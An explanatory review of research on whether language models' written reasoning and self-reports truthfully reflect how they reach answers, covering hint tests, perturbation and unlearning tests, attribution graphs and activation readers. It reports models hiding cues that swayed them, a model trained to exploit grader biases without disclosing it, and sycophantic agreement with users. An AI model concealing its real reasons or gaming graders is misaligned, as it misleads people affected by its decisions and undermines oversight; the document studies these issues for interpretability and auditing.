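The imagined bank loan program's message "income too low" was false when the postcode alone decided the refusal, but only incomplete when a refusal required both a listed postcode and a low income. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint could likewise be either false or incomplete, and the hint test can't show which.

Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result in three small models, where at least 80% of the switched answers came with a silent text. They then applied other tests to the silent texts. One replaced the whole text with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings and about 60% of the time in one, but in none of 83 cases for Gemma 3 4B on one dataset. Another test used extra training to make the model unlearn one reasoning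 step at a time. At least half of the Llama 3.2 3B texts that could be tested this way passed, though a text needs only one step that matters to pass.

In their most persuasive experiment, they took the text that a model had written under the professor hint and attached it to the original question without the hint. The hinted answer became more likely even though neither the question nor the text mentioned a professor, so the hint had shaped the text, which in turn influenced the answer. In one example, a model wrote a text that didn't mention the hint but interpreted "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear of obstacles, which helped it reach the hinted option. Such a text helps produce the answer rather than just justifying it afterwards, but it doesn't explain why the model stretched the meaning of the phrase.

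Other reasoning texts that don't mention the cue seem to have very little influence on the answer. When Zaman and Srivastava put the answer in the question's metadata, most of its effect did not pass through the text. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a cue raised the share of a small model's answers that agreed with it from 37% to 95%, and most of the model's reasoning steps then had no noticeable influence on the answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared texts in which the same model reached opposite answers to the same question, and found them 96% as similar as texts that reached the same answer. Reasoning that fits both answers can't explain why the model gave one of them. GPT-4o was an exception, since its reasoning did change with its answer.

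### Does a second try reveal the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many texts omit the hint only because a short text has to leave things out. Their evidence is a measure called faithful@k. They generated 128 texts per question, kept those whose answer switched to the hint, and estimated the chance that at least one of k texts mentions it. If n texts switched and c of them mention the hint, the chance is:

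1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts from n. Suppose that 10 texts switched and 2 of them mention the professor. One text picked at random has a 20% chance of mentioning the professor. If five are picked, the chance that at least one does is 1 − C(8, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

Under the professor hint, Gemma reached almost 0.9 with 16 texts, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. Extra texts made little difference for the metadata hint or for one that marked an option with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava read Gemma's steep rise as a sign that the professor hint shapes its reasoning every time, but that a single text often fails to mention it. They argue that if mentions were just luck, the curves for the different hints should have grown in similar ways.

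But chance could produce much the same curves. On the largest dataset, Gemma mentioned the professor in about 17% of its switched answers and the metadata in about 0.4%. If each text had those chances, independently of the others, at least one of 16 texts would mention the professor 95% of the time and the metadata 7% of the time. The researchers also drew more texts rather than longer ones, and a loan officer normally reads only one.

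The automatic judge's errors add to the doubt. In a check against 100 hand-labelled texts, only 36% of the texts it marked as acknowledging the hint did so, and it identified only 31% of all the texts that did. Zaman and Srivastava reran the dots and unlearning tests on texts that contained no words from the hint, and the results held. This doesn't solve the problem for faithful@k, where one false detection among 16 texts counts as a mention.

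Their distinction still holds without this measure. The hint test can show that chains of thought leave out things that changed the answer, but it can't show that the reasons they include are false. This distinction may be of little help to someone affected by a decision. An applicant who is told only about her income has no reason to challenge the use of her postcode, whether the explanation was incomplete or invented.

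How much an omission matters also depends on what the reader wants to know. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model with long or complicated tasks. It regards an accurate record of every step as a very demanding standard. This view is reasonable for someone who wants to catch a model planning something elaborate, because the model may need the scratchpad to do it. It is less useful for detecting a bias against a postcode, which can change a decision without the model having to work anything out.

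A high score on the hint test is weak reassurance too. It shows that a model mentions the kind of conspicuous cues that researchers plant, and developers could train a model to do that without making it any more likely to mention other influences. The test also yields few usable cases when models rarely follow the hints. Llama 3.3 70B followed the black squares on only 6 of 500 questions in one of Zaman and Srivastava's datasets. Anthropic noted in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model used planted clues much less often than its predecessors, which made the company's existing tests less informative.

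For a decision that affects people, it is better to test the suspected influence directly. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated way to do this for hiring, loan approval and university admissions. Language models propose features that might matter, and the software checks whether each one makes a statistically significant difference to the decisions without appearing among the stated reasons. Across seven models, it detected gender, race, religion and ethnicity, which researchers had already identified by hand, as well as Spanish fluency, English proficiency and the formality of the applicant's writing. Some of these could be legitimate grounds for a particular job, but applicants can't dispute grounds they haven't been told about. A lender could check whether postcodes influence its decisions in the same way, by running each application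 twice with only the postcode changed and counting how many decisions change.

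## Does a language model's written reasoning produce its answer?

The hint test doesn't show whether the reasoning a model does write affects its answer. To find out, researchers change that reasoning and see whether the answer changes too.

Tamera Lanham and colleagues set out four such changes in 2023, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*:

| Change to the text | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
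|---|---|---|
| cut it short and ask for the answer | the model didn't need the missing steps | the missing steps contributed |
| put a mistake in one step and let the model continue | the model ignored or repaired the mistake | the model relied on the text |
| reword it | the exact wording doesn't matter | the wording may carry information that readers would miss |
| replace it with dots | the model didn't need the words | the words contributed |

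The dots also test whether extra computation alone improves the answer. Each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, so dots add computation without any written reasoning. If dots raised accuracy as much as a chain of thought does, the written reasoning would not explain the improvement.

Lanham and colleagues tried all four on a model with 175 billion weights, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Dots didn't raise accuracy and rewording hardly affected it, so the benefit seemed to come from what the words meant. The reasoning could also change answers without improving them. On a set of logic questions, it affected answers more than on any other set except algebra, but accuracy rose only from 42% to 43%.

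### One wrong number

In one of the algebra problems, 30% of a population own at least one television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model has to find what percentage of the population own at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then had another model add a mistake to the reasoning, which changed 24% to 20% but left the question unchanged. The first model continued from there, calculated that 20% of 30% is 6%, and found that 6% was not an option. It chose 4.67%, although the correct answer was slightly closer to 6%.

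Here the wrong number changed the answer. The model could instead have pointed out that the question says 24%, or gone on to 7.2% without comment. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often models follow such errors. They took questions that a small model had answered correctly in several steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. This is how often the model then gave a wrong answer:

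| Model | School maths | Exam questions | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

DeepSeek's model had special training in reasoning, which may have taught it to check its work. Changing a number made Gemma answer wrongly in 3.9% of cases on school maths and 64.5% on harder arithmetic. False statements in words misled Gemma less often, in 18.6% of cases on the same harder arithmetic. The 40.9% for hard reasoning is probably too high, because the scoring software marked some correct answers as wrong. In a random sample, two human checkers put the rate at 24%, where the software had put it at 44%. The 24% is still higher than the rate for exam questions (15%) or school maths (0%).

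When the answer stays right, it is difficult to tell whether the model repaired the mistake or ignored it. Jia and Mu used a language model to sort these cases, and it labelled between 4% and 89% of them as ignoring the mistake, depending on how they instructed it. Models can also repair a mistake without mentioning it. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models a partial solution in which "$7 less than $40" was calculated as $89. Some called this a typo and recalculated, and some carried on with the wrong figure. Another promised to correct any mistakes but never identified this one. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models sometimes reached the right answer from corrupted reasoning even when the researchers had hidden the question. They must have used the faulty text, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the text had no effect.

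A proof checker rejects a proof if any line doesn't follow from the lines it cites, even if the conclusion is true. A language model can write 7.2% below a line that implies 6%. Checking Peter's proof tree also means checking how Prolog reached its answer, but checking every step of a chain of thought may show that the argument is sound without showing that the model used it.

### Reasoning after the answer is settled

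In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model's answer is settled. They interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at many points in their reasoning and made them answer immediately. They also trained a small classifier to predict the final answer from the models' activations. For comparison, they had another language model read the reasoning so far and judge whether that text had reached a final answer.

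On general exam questions, the forced answers and the classifier usually matched the final answer from the start, long before the reader could predict it. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began close to guessing. For DeepSeek-R1, they improved at nearly the same rate, so the text seemed to reveal the answer about as fast as the model worked it out. GPT-OSS still had a mismatch on the science questions, about half as large as on the easier exam questions.

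On an exam question about the meaning of "New World Order", the classifier was over 90% confident of DeepSeek-R1's answer before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through the four options three times. In 215 of 522 exam answers, the classifier's confidence started at 90% or more and never dropped below that. In other cases the reasoning changed the outcome. On a question about Python 3, the classifier reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right for Python 2. At step 38, the model noted the difference between the versions, and the classifier's prediction changed to another option.

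The researchers also tried stopping the model's reasoning early and using the classifier's prediction as the answer. On the exam questions, stopping as soon as the classifier was 95% confident kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with 68% fewer tokens. On the science questions, stopping at 80% confidence kept the same share of accuracy with half the tokens.

### Making a model unlearn a step

Text that comes too late to affect the answer may still describe the knowledge behind it. Deleting a sentence from the text can't test this, because the model may still have the fact in its weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore changed the weights:

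1. Have the model answer a question with a chain of thought and again without one. Keep the question if the answers agree.
2. Take one step of the reasoning and briefly train the model to make that step's main words less likely.
3. Ask the question again, without a chain of thought, and see whether the answer changes.
4. Ask 20 other questions to check that the training hasn't damaged the model more widely.
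5. Restore the original weights and repeat with the next step.

Across four small models and four sets of questions, making the model unlearn at least one step of its written reasoning changed the answer in 22% to 71% of cases. Inserting a mistake into the reasoning changed the answer in 16% to 65%. Tutek and colleagues treat the unlearning figures as a minimum, because a model may have another route to the same answer, or the unlearning may fail. Answers also changed more often when the unlearning was stronger, which they took as a sign that the reasoning was generally faithful. But stronger unlearning also does more damage to the model, which could change answers even if the model didn't use the written reasoning to reach them.

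The test covers only questions that the model answers the same way with or without a chain of thought. It can therefore show that a chain of thought describes knowledge the model uses, but not that writing the chain of thought produced the answer.

A model can also do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three models to score higher on one test and then tested them on the others. Training on the unlearning test raised scores on tests that don't change the weights in 47 of 55 comparisons. Training on one of Lanham's four tests raised the score on another in only 96 of 144 comparisons. A model's "faithfulness score" may therefore depend heavily on the choice of test.

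### Can a reader spot the steps that matter?

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* measures the importance of each step in a chain of thought by rerunning the model. The researchers had the model finish the problem 50 times from every point in the chain and counted how often it reached its original answer. They counted a step as important if it shifted this rate by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry solution, two sentences that look equally important on the page had very different effects. The model first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which had no effect on the rate. Later it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the rate from about 52% to 94%.

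Only about 2% of the steps in a small model's maths solutions passed this threshold. The researchers asked other language models to identify these steps from the text, and even the best did poorly. They then trained judges for the task and looked at the 0.5% of steps that the better judges rated most important. Of these steps, 55% to 60% were actually important in solutions with a wrong answer, compared with only 8% to 16% in solutions with a right answer.

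Those judges were language models, but people may not do much better. Tutek and colleagues asked people to rate how well individual steps supported the model's answer. The correlation between their ratings and the effect of making the model unlearn a step was only 0.15.

A step that fails the 10-point threshold may still be necessary. If the model would work out the same intermediate result on every run, writing it down doesn't change the odds of the final answer, even though a different result would have led to a different answer. Removing a step can also understate its importance if other steps repeat its content. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. For Claude Opus 4.6 on medical questions, this changed the answer less than 2% of the time. The answer could still have depended on the text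 as a whole, just as a loan applicant with two sufficient grounds for refusal would still be refused if either one were removed.

Basu and Chakraborty's most striking contrast is less well supported. OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer in 88% of removal tests on film reviews, which they take as evidence of genuine reasoning. But when they gave it only one sentence of its reasoning, it repeated its original verdict just 1.6% of the time. The verdict could only be "positive" or "negative", so guessing would have matched about half the time. The most likely explanation is that o4-mini often gave no usable answer. If the removal tests counted those cases as changes, the 88% is too high.

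### Does repeated sampling help?

A common way to improve accuracy is to have a model solve a problem several times and take the most frequent answer. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) used 100 school maths problems to test whether this also makes the reasoning more faithful. Mehta measured faithfulness as the share of written solutions whose answer differs from the one the model gives when told to answer without explanation.

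| Model | 1 solution | 5 solutions | 20 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model and that Claude's reasoning became much more faithful, perhaps because it was "overthinking". This is hard to accept because the score is an average over solutions the model writes separately, without seeing the others. Asking for five solutions instead of one should make the average more precise but not raise or lower it. A jump from 0.27 to 0.89 and then a drop to 0.66 more likely comes from a fault in the experiment, such as software that failed to read some answers.

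Voting also makes the answer harder to explain, because no single chain of thought fully accounts for it. In one of the paper's examples, the system answers 72 because four solutions give 72 and only one gives 62.

### When the model needs the text

According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Scott Emmons and colleagues found in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform well. The design of language models gives a reason to expect this. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's fixed number of layers limits how many steps in a row it can carry out internally. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them as input, and people can then read them too.

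Much of the evidence fits the idea that written reasoning affects a model's answer more when the model would struggle without it. When Lanham and colleagues gave models sums of between 2 and 16 numbers, the written working changed the answer more often on the harder sums. On seven of their eight sets of questions, it also changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's, presumably because the larger model could do more without it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found the same trend with medical questions, though only 23 of its 150 questions were hard.

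But a model may follow a text even when it doesn't need to work in steps. Jia and Mu found that mistakes in the text led Gemma to wrong answers in 7.5% of cases on high-school psychology and 53.7% on "global facts", a subject that mostly tests recall. A model that hasn't learned a figure may use the one in the text. These results show that the text can affect the answer, but not that the model needed to reason in writing.

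Emmons and colleagues' argument gives no reason to trust written reasoning on easy questions, since the model can answer them without it. The evidence on matters of judgement is more mixed. Pan and colleagues report that written reasoning improves accuracy mainly in maths and symbolic logic, with little or no benefit elsewhere. When GPT-5.4 classified film reviews in Basu and Chakraborty's study, removing a step changed its verdict 0.1% of the time. In tests on three other models, removing a step changed the verdict 28% to 35% of the time for invented reviews with conflicting evidence, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, compared with 3% to 18% for reviews that pointed only one way. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, a small model judged whether people had behaved badly in situations they described, and 58% of its responses contained at least one important step.

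Many loan applications are easy in this sense. A model can probably refuse an applicant with a low income and large debts without writing anything first, so any reasons it writes may not affect the decision. The reasoning is more likely to affect the outcome when an applicant has a low income but has never missed a payment. The lender would have to change the written reasoning and run the model again to find out whether it did.

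## Can a language model's own computation be read or reported?

When a model's written reasoning doesn't affect its answer, the steps that led to the answer are somewhere in its activations. Researchers can look for them there or try to get the model to report them truthfully. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, add 36 and 59. The model answered 95 and, when asked how, described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers traced the calculation inside the network and found that the model had used a different method.

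### Swapping activations

The simplest way to test whether some activations matter is to replace them. This is called activation patching, and Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate it with capital cities:

1. Give the model "Paris is the capital of", which it completes with "France".
2. Give it "Rome is the capital of" and save the activations.
3. Run the Paris prompt again, but at one token and one layer, overwrite the activations with those saved from the Rome prompt.
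4. See whether the answer changes to "Italy". If it does, the activations at that point carried information about the city that the model used.
5. Repeat this at other tokens and layers to map where the information is.

This is the same kind of test as changing an applicant's income and rerunning the loan program, except that the change is inside the network.

Pan and colleagues describe experiments of this kind on two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Early layers work out the intermediate answer (Texas), and later layers use it. The network got many answers wrong because it finished the first step too late. Copying activations from a later layer back to an earlier one could correct them.

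To use patching, a researcher needs a specific question and a suitable pair of prompts. Patching shows where information is, but not all the steps that produced it.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the intermediate steps behind one output. It extends the idea of attributions, which score a classifier's inputs, to what happens between input and output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one as follows:

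1. Train a second network to imitate parts of the model, using units called features. Single neurons often respond to many unrelated things, whereas a feature often responds to one recognisable thing. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for an average token.
2. Label features by reading the texts that activate them.
3. Run the imitation on the prompt. Wherever it differs from the original model, add an "error node" to make up the difference. Copy the attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, from the original.
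4. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later feature and to the output.
5. Remove the parts with little influence, and group similar features by hand.
6. Suppress or swap features in the original model to see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the imitation, which may reach the same output by a different route from the original model. For the Dallas question, the graph showed Dallas activating features for Texas, which helped produce the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

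### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In simplified form, the graph for 36 + 59 has two paths:

```
rough size:   something near 36 + something near 60  ->  sum near 92
last digit:   a number ending in 6 + one ending in 9 ->  sum ends in 5
combined:     95
```

The model does not need to carry a 1, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Ameisen and colleagues also show a third path of intermediate precision.

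The researchers tested the graph by suppressing features. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the estimate of the sum hardly changed, but the model confidently answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, which has the same last digit as 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. So the experiments support the separation into two paths better than the exact arithmetic on each path.

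The same features were also active when the model processed an academic citation. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995, a date the model can work out by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

The researchers repeated the trace on the conversation in which the model described carrying the 1, and found the same two paths. They think the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its weights until the sums came out right, while it learned to explain addition from text written by people who carry.

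A model's account can also be right. In another example, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has high blood pressure and pain in her upper abdomen. The model suggested asking about visual disturbances and gave probable preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as the reason. Suppressing the graph's features for preeclampsia changed the suggested question to one about appetite, which would fit a gallbladder or bile duct problem, so the stated reason had influenced the answer.

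### How much the graphs capture

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those prompts the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model did.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the imitation of a smaller model, without error nodes, on prompts where the model was right but not very confident. The imitation chose the same next token as the model half the time. In one of their example graphs, features accounted for 80% of the important connections on a measure that gives partial credit, and 61% on a stricter one. Removing minor parts to make a graph readable typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%.

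The method's largest gap is that it copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them. The researchers asked Claude when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered B because of features that mark the text after "(B)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention.

This gap matters for cases like the hint test. On one maths problem, Lindsey and colleagues saw that Claude was working backwards from an answer the user had suggested, even though its chain of thought looked like an ordinary calculation. But the graph could not show why the model had attended to the suggestion.

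Inspection can still reveal something a model has been trained not to disclose. The team examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in its automatic graders without disclosing it. One supposed bias was that the graders favoured poems ending with a verse about the poem itself. Features representing these biases were active when the model began such a verse, and suppressing them cut the probability of the verse from about 48% to 12%. The team knew what to look for, but an auditor of a commercial model might not.

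### Newer tools for reading activations

Grouping features by hand takes a lot of work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model do it. The method ignores how the features influence one another and was tested on only one model and 15 reference graphs. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected words in a chain of thought and builds a small graph for each sentence, which lets researchers compare the written step with the computation behind it.

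Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that even a tidy graph is hard for most people to read. Other tools therefore describe activations in words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes four, each trained on about a million examples. Training took only 90 chip-hours for a model with 70 billion weights. The paper's tests used activations from halfway through the network, while the oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reads every layer.

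An activation oracle's answers can be plausible but wrong. They can also be too generic to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a study of safety tasks in which this was true of about half of the free-text answers.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation's numbers from the description alone. During training, they judge each description by how closely the rebuilt numbers match the originals. According to the LessWrong post on the method, AI agents with access to these descriptions outperformed agents without them at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

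A close match shows that the description contains the information, but a person might not interpret the description in the way the second model uses it. The two models train together, so they could start using certain words as a private code. Rewording the description and rebuilding the activation from the new wording would help detect this. The description may also include information that was present in the activations but didn't affect the answer, so researchers would still need patching to find out which information mattered.

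### Checking a self-report against the facts

To score a model's report about itself, researchers need another way to find out the truth. Pres and colleagues list several kinds of self-description, which suggest different checks:

| What the model reports | How to check it |
|---|---|
| it would refuse one request but not another | make both requests |
| it gets about 70% of maths questions right | mark its answers to many maths questions |
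| one of its features responds to a certain kind of text | measure that feature on texts of that kind and others |
| patching a certain layer would change its answer | patch the layer |

The last two checks test the model's self-report against the results of inspecting its computation. In earlier work, some of the same researchers trained models to answer questions about their own internal computations, including the effects of patching.

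Reports of confidence need a scoring rule that rewards honesty. One such rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right 60% of the time and states 60%, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it states 90% instead, the average penalty rises to 0.33. Models are often overconfident. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* describes a 2026 study in which a simple formula applied to a model's activations could predict whether its answer was correct, while its stated confidence carried almost no information about this.

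Researchers can also check a model's report against a preference they already know. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes work by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained models to report how they weigh the features of options such as hypothetical flats. For example, if a model gives natural light three times as much weight as ceiling height when it chooses between flats, a truthful report would include that ratio.

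### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

A correct report doesn't prove that a model has special access to its own workings. A model that rejects a loan application could correctly give low income as the reason just because lenders usually consider income, and another model could make the same inference.

According to Hase and Potts, Binder and colleagues (2024) found that a model could predict its own output for a given input more accurately than another model could. This is evidence that the first model has special access to itself if the other model has had a fair chance to learn how the first behaves.

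However, a model may be able to predict its answer without knowing how it reaches it. If Claude were asked what it would answer to 36 + 59, it could run its usual addition, report 95 and still describe the wrong method. A version of the prediction test by Li and colleagues (2025) comes closer to testing whether a model knows its reasons, because the model has to predict how it would answer a question with a cue removed. A model that can do this can identify whether the cue changed its answer.

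### People misreport their reasons too

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made a similar comparison with people in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They describe shoppers who judged four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. In other experiments, people's explanations of their own behaviour resembled the guesses of observers who had only read a description of the situation. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain themselves with common theories about why anyone would act that way, and Claude's description of carrying the 1 fits this pattern.

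In a choice-blindness experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed people the rejected photograph as if it were the one they had chosen, and asked them to explain their choice. Most people didn't notice the switch, and some justified their choice with details that only the rejected face had.

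People can't reliably explain their own reasoning either, including physicians who can't explain rules they follow correctly, but society doesn't rely only on their accounts. A loan officer has a manager, keeps records, follows written rules and can lose the job, and a rejected applicant can ask someone else to review the decision. The comparison with people may make it seem unfair to demand truthful self-reports from models, but it is a reason to build similar checks around models rather than to trust what they write about themselves. Some checks are also easier with a model. An auditor can run it again on the same application with a different postcode and no memory of the first run, whereas a loan officer would remember the application.

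### Training a model to report what swayed it

Hase and Potts train models to write reasoning that lets a reader predict what they would do in a different situation. The main version works as follows:

1. Give the model a question with and without a cue, as in the hint test.
2. Show a second model the cued question, the reasoning and the answer, and have it predict the first model's answer without the cue.
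3. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its reasoning to be open about the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts.
4. Train the model towards reasoning that leads to correct predictions and away from reasoning that doesn't.

This penalises a model for not reporting a cue that changed its answer, and for citing one that didn't. The score is √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers not flagged). On a set of logic questions, training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b raised the share of influenced answers that the second model detected from 12% to 87%, with fewer than 3% false alarms, so the score rose from about 34% to at least 92%. Across four sets of questions, the score rose by 31 to 48 points.

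In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model answered no and called the matter minor. After training, it first argued that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and again answered no. The model's explanation of how it reached its answer is now more truthful, and it shows the reader that the answer is poorly justified.

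With the largest Qwen3 model, training also scored 25 points higher than the best of several prompts, one of which described the test. The same model's score doubled from 35% to 70% on cues absent from training. But when the cue counted against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%.

The results were also much weaker for more general changes to a question, such as swapping "most" for "least". The second model's predictions improved by about 2 points on the logic questions and not at all on a broad set of exam questions. On two other sets, they improved because the model's answers became more predictable, not because its reasoning became more informative. Learning to report cues didn't help with these general changes, or vice versa.

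FaithMATE, a system by Sun and colleagues, uses a different target. It generates several chains of thought for each question, scores them with an existing faithfulness test, and trains the model to prefer the best to the worst. On a scale that allows changes of up to 2, this method raised scores by an average of only 0.020, and training the model just to imitate the best chains raised them by 0.013. Merging separately trained versions of a model helped more. For Llama 3.1 8B, one merge raised the score on the test that cuts the reasoning short from 0.12 to 0.38, although it made the model less stable when the reasoning was reworded.

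In one example, a model had to choose a good way to improve health. Before training, it chose a spa trip but argued that spas don't do much for health. After training, it cited the supplied fact that rest is good for health. The new reasoning fits the answer better, but a model trained only to sound convincing would improve in the same way.

Pres and colleagues propose making agreement between a model's behaviour and its self-descriptions a general training goal. Their basic score is 0 when the two agree and −1 when they don't. Training can improve this score by correcting the description or changing the behaviour. If a loan model reports that it ignores postcodes but it uses them, the lender would probably want to change the behaviour.

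They accept that a model could also score well by giving answers so cautious that nothing contradicts them. A loan model that always reports that "many factors" influenced its decision would be consistent but useless. They also cite experiments in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with users, so they recommend combining it with training for helpful and specific answers.

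### Truthful or merely plausible?

A model can do well in this kind of training by learning to detect what influenced its answer, or by learning which influences are usually worth mentioning. If a prompt contains a professor's opinion, either strategy may lead the model to mention the professor.

To tell truthful reports from plausible guesses, researchers should compare models that read the same text but have different reasons for their outputs. They could take two copies of a loan model that has learned to report its influences, and train one to count certain postcodes against applicants, using only example decisions and no text that describes the rule. If both copies then refuse the same application from one of those postcodes, truthful reports would differ, while guesses based on what usually matters to lenders would be the same. An odd rule, such as a penalty for surnames that begin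 with M, would be a stricter test because it would be harder to guess.

The models in Hase and Potts' study improved on new cues, which suggests that they learned more than a list of phrases to mention. But they did not improve on cues that argue against an option, as they should have if they could generally detect what had influenced them. They seem to have learned to report one broad kind of influence.

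Asking a model how it adds 36 and 59 was once a good test too, because the plausible account differed from the true one. The test is less useful now that Lindsey and colleagues' findings are public. A model trained on text about their study could describe an estimate near 92 and a last digit of 5 without access to its activations, even if it adds in some other way.

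## Can an answer be justified when the process behind it cannot be explained?

A reader can check that 36 and 59 add up to 95 without knowing how Claude added them. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but if a language model proposes 83 and 97, anyone can multiply them to check.

Developers can split the work between a language model, which does the part that needs language or ingenuity, and a separate program that people understand, which derives the answer or checks it. The model may translate a question into logic for an engine such as Prolog to answer, or write a proof for a checker to accept or reject.

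### Translating questions for a logic engine

Two systems from 2023, Faithful CoT and Logic-LM, are early examples of the translation approach. In Faithful CoT, the model turned a question into English steps mixed with code, and a conventional interpreter or planner ran the code to get the answer. In Logic-LM, the model wrote the problem in a formal language for a solver, and revised its translation if the solver returned an error message. It is hard to tell whether the written steps in an ordinary chain of thought produced the answer. In these two systems, the answer came from running the code or formal translation, but nothing explains why the model wrote it that way.

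The engine can also be s(CASP), which builds proof trees for negative answers too. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot in which a language model turns the user's remarks into logical statements and s(CASP) reasons with them. If the user is talking about *Titanic*, a rule that links films with an actor in common can suggest *Catch Me If You Can* as the next topic, because Leonardo DiCaprio is in both. The language model also supplies some links, for example that *Titanic* and a Batman film both have a hero who sacrifices himself for others, and s(CASP) uses this like any other fact.

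Tudor and colleagues call the derivation both the explanation and the justification of a decision. The derivation explains the engine's part of the process, but it justifies the answer only if the facts are true, and here some of them depend on what a language model learned about film plots in training.

In *Do LLMs Dream of Discrete Algorithms?*, Coelho, Li and Tee (2025) restrict the model to combining Prolog components that people wrote in advance, and they report that this improved precision on a benchmark of multi-step questions. They also describe how a model's loose associations can lead it to treat "it is sunny" as if it meant "it is day", which is false under the midnight sun in Sweden. If a model made that mistake while translating, the engine would reason correctly from a false premise.

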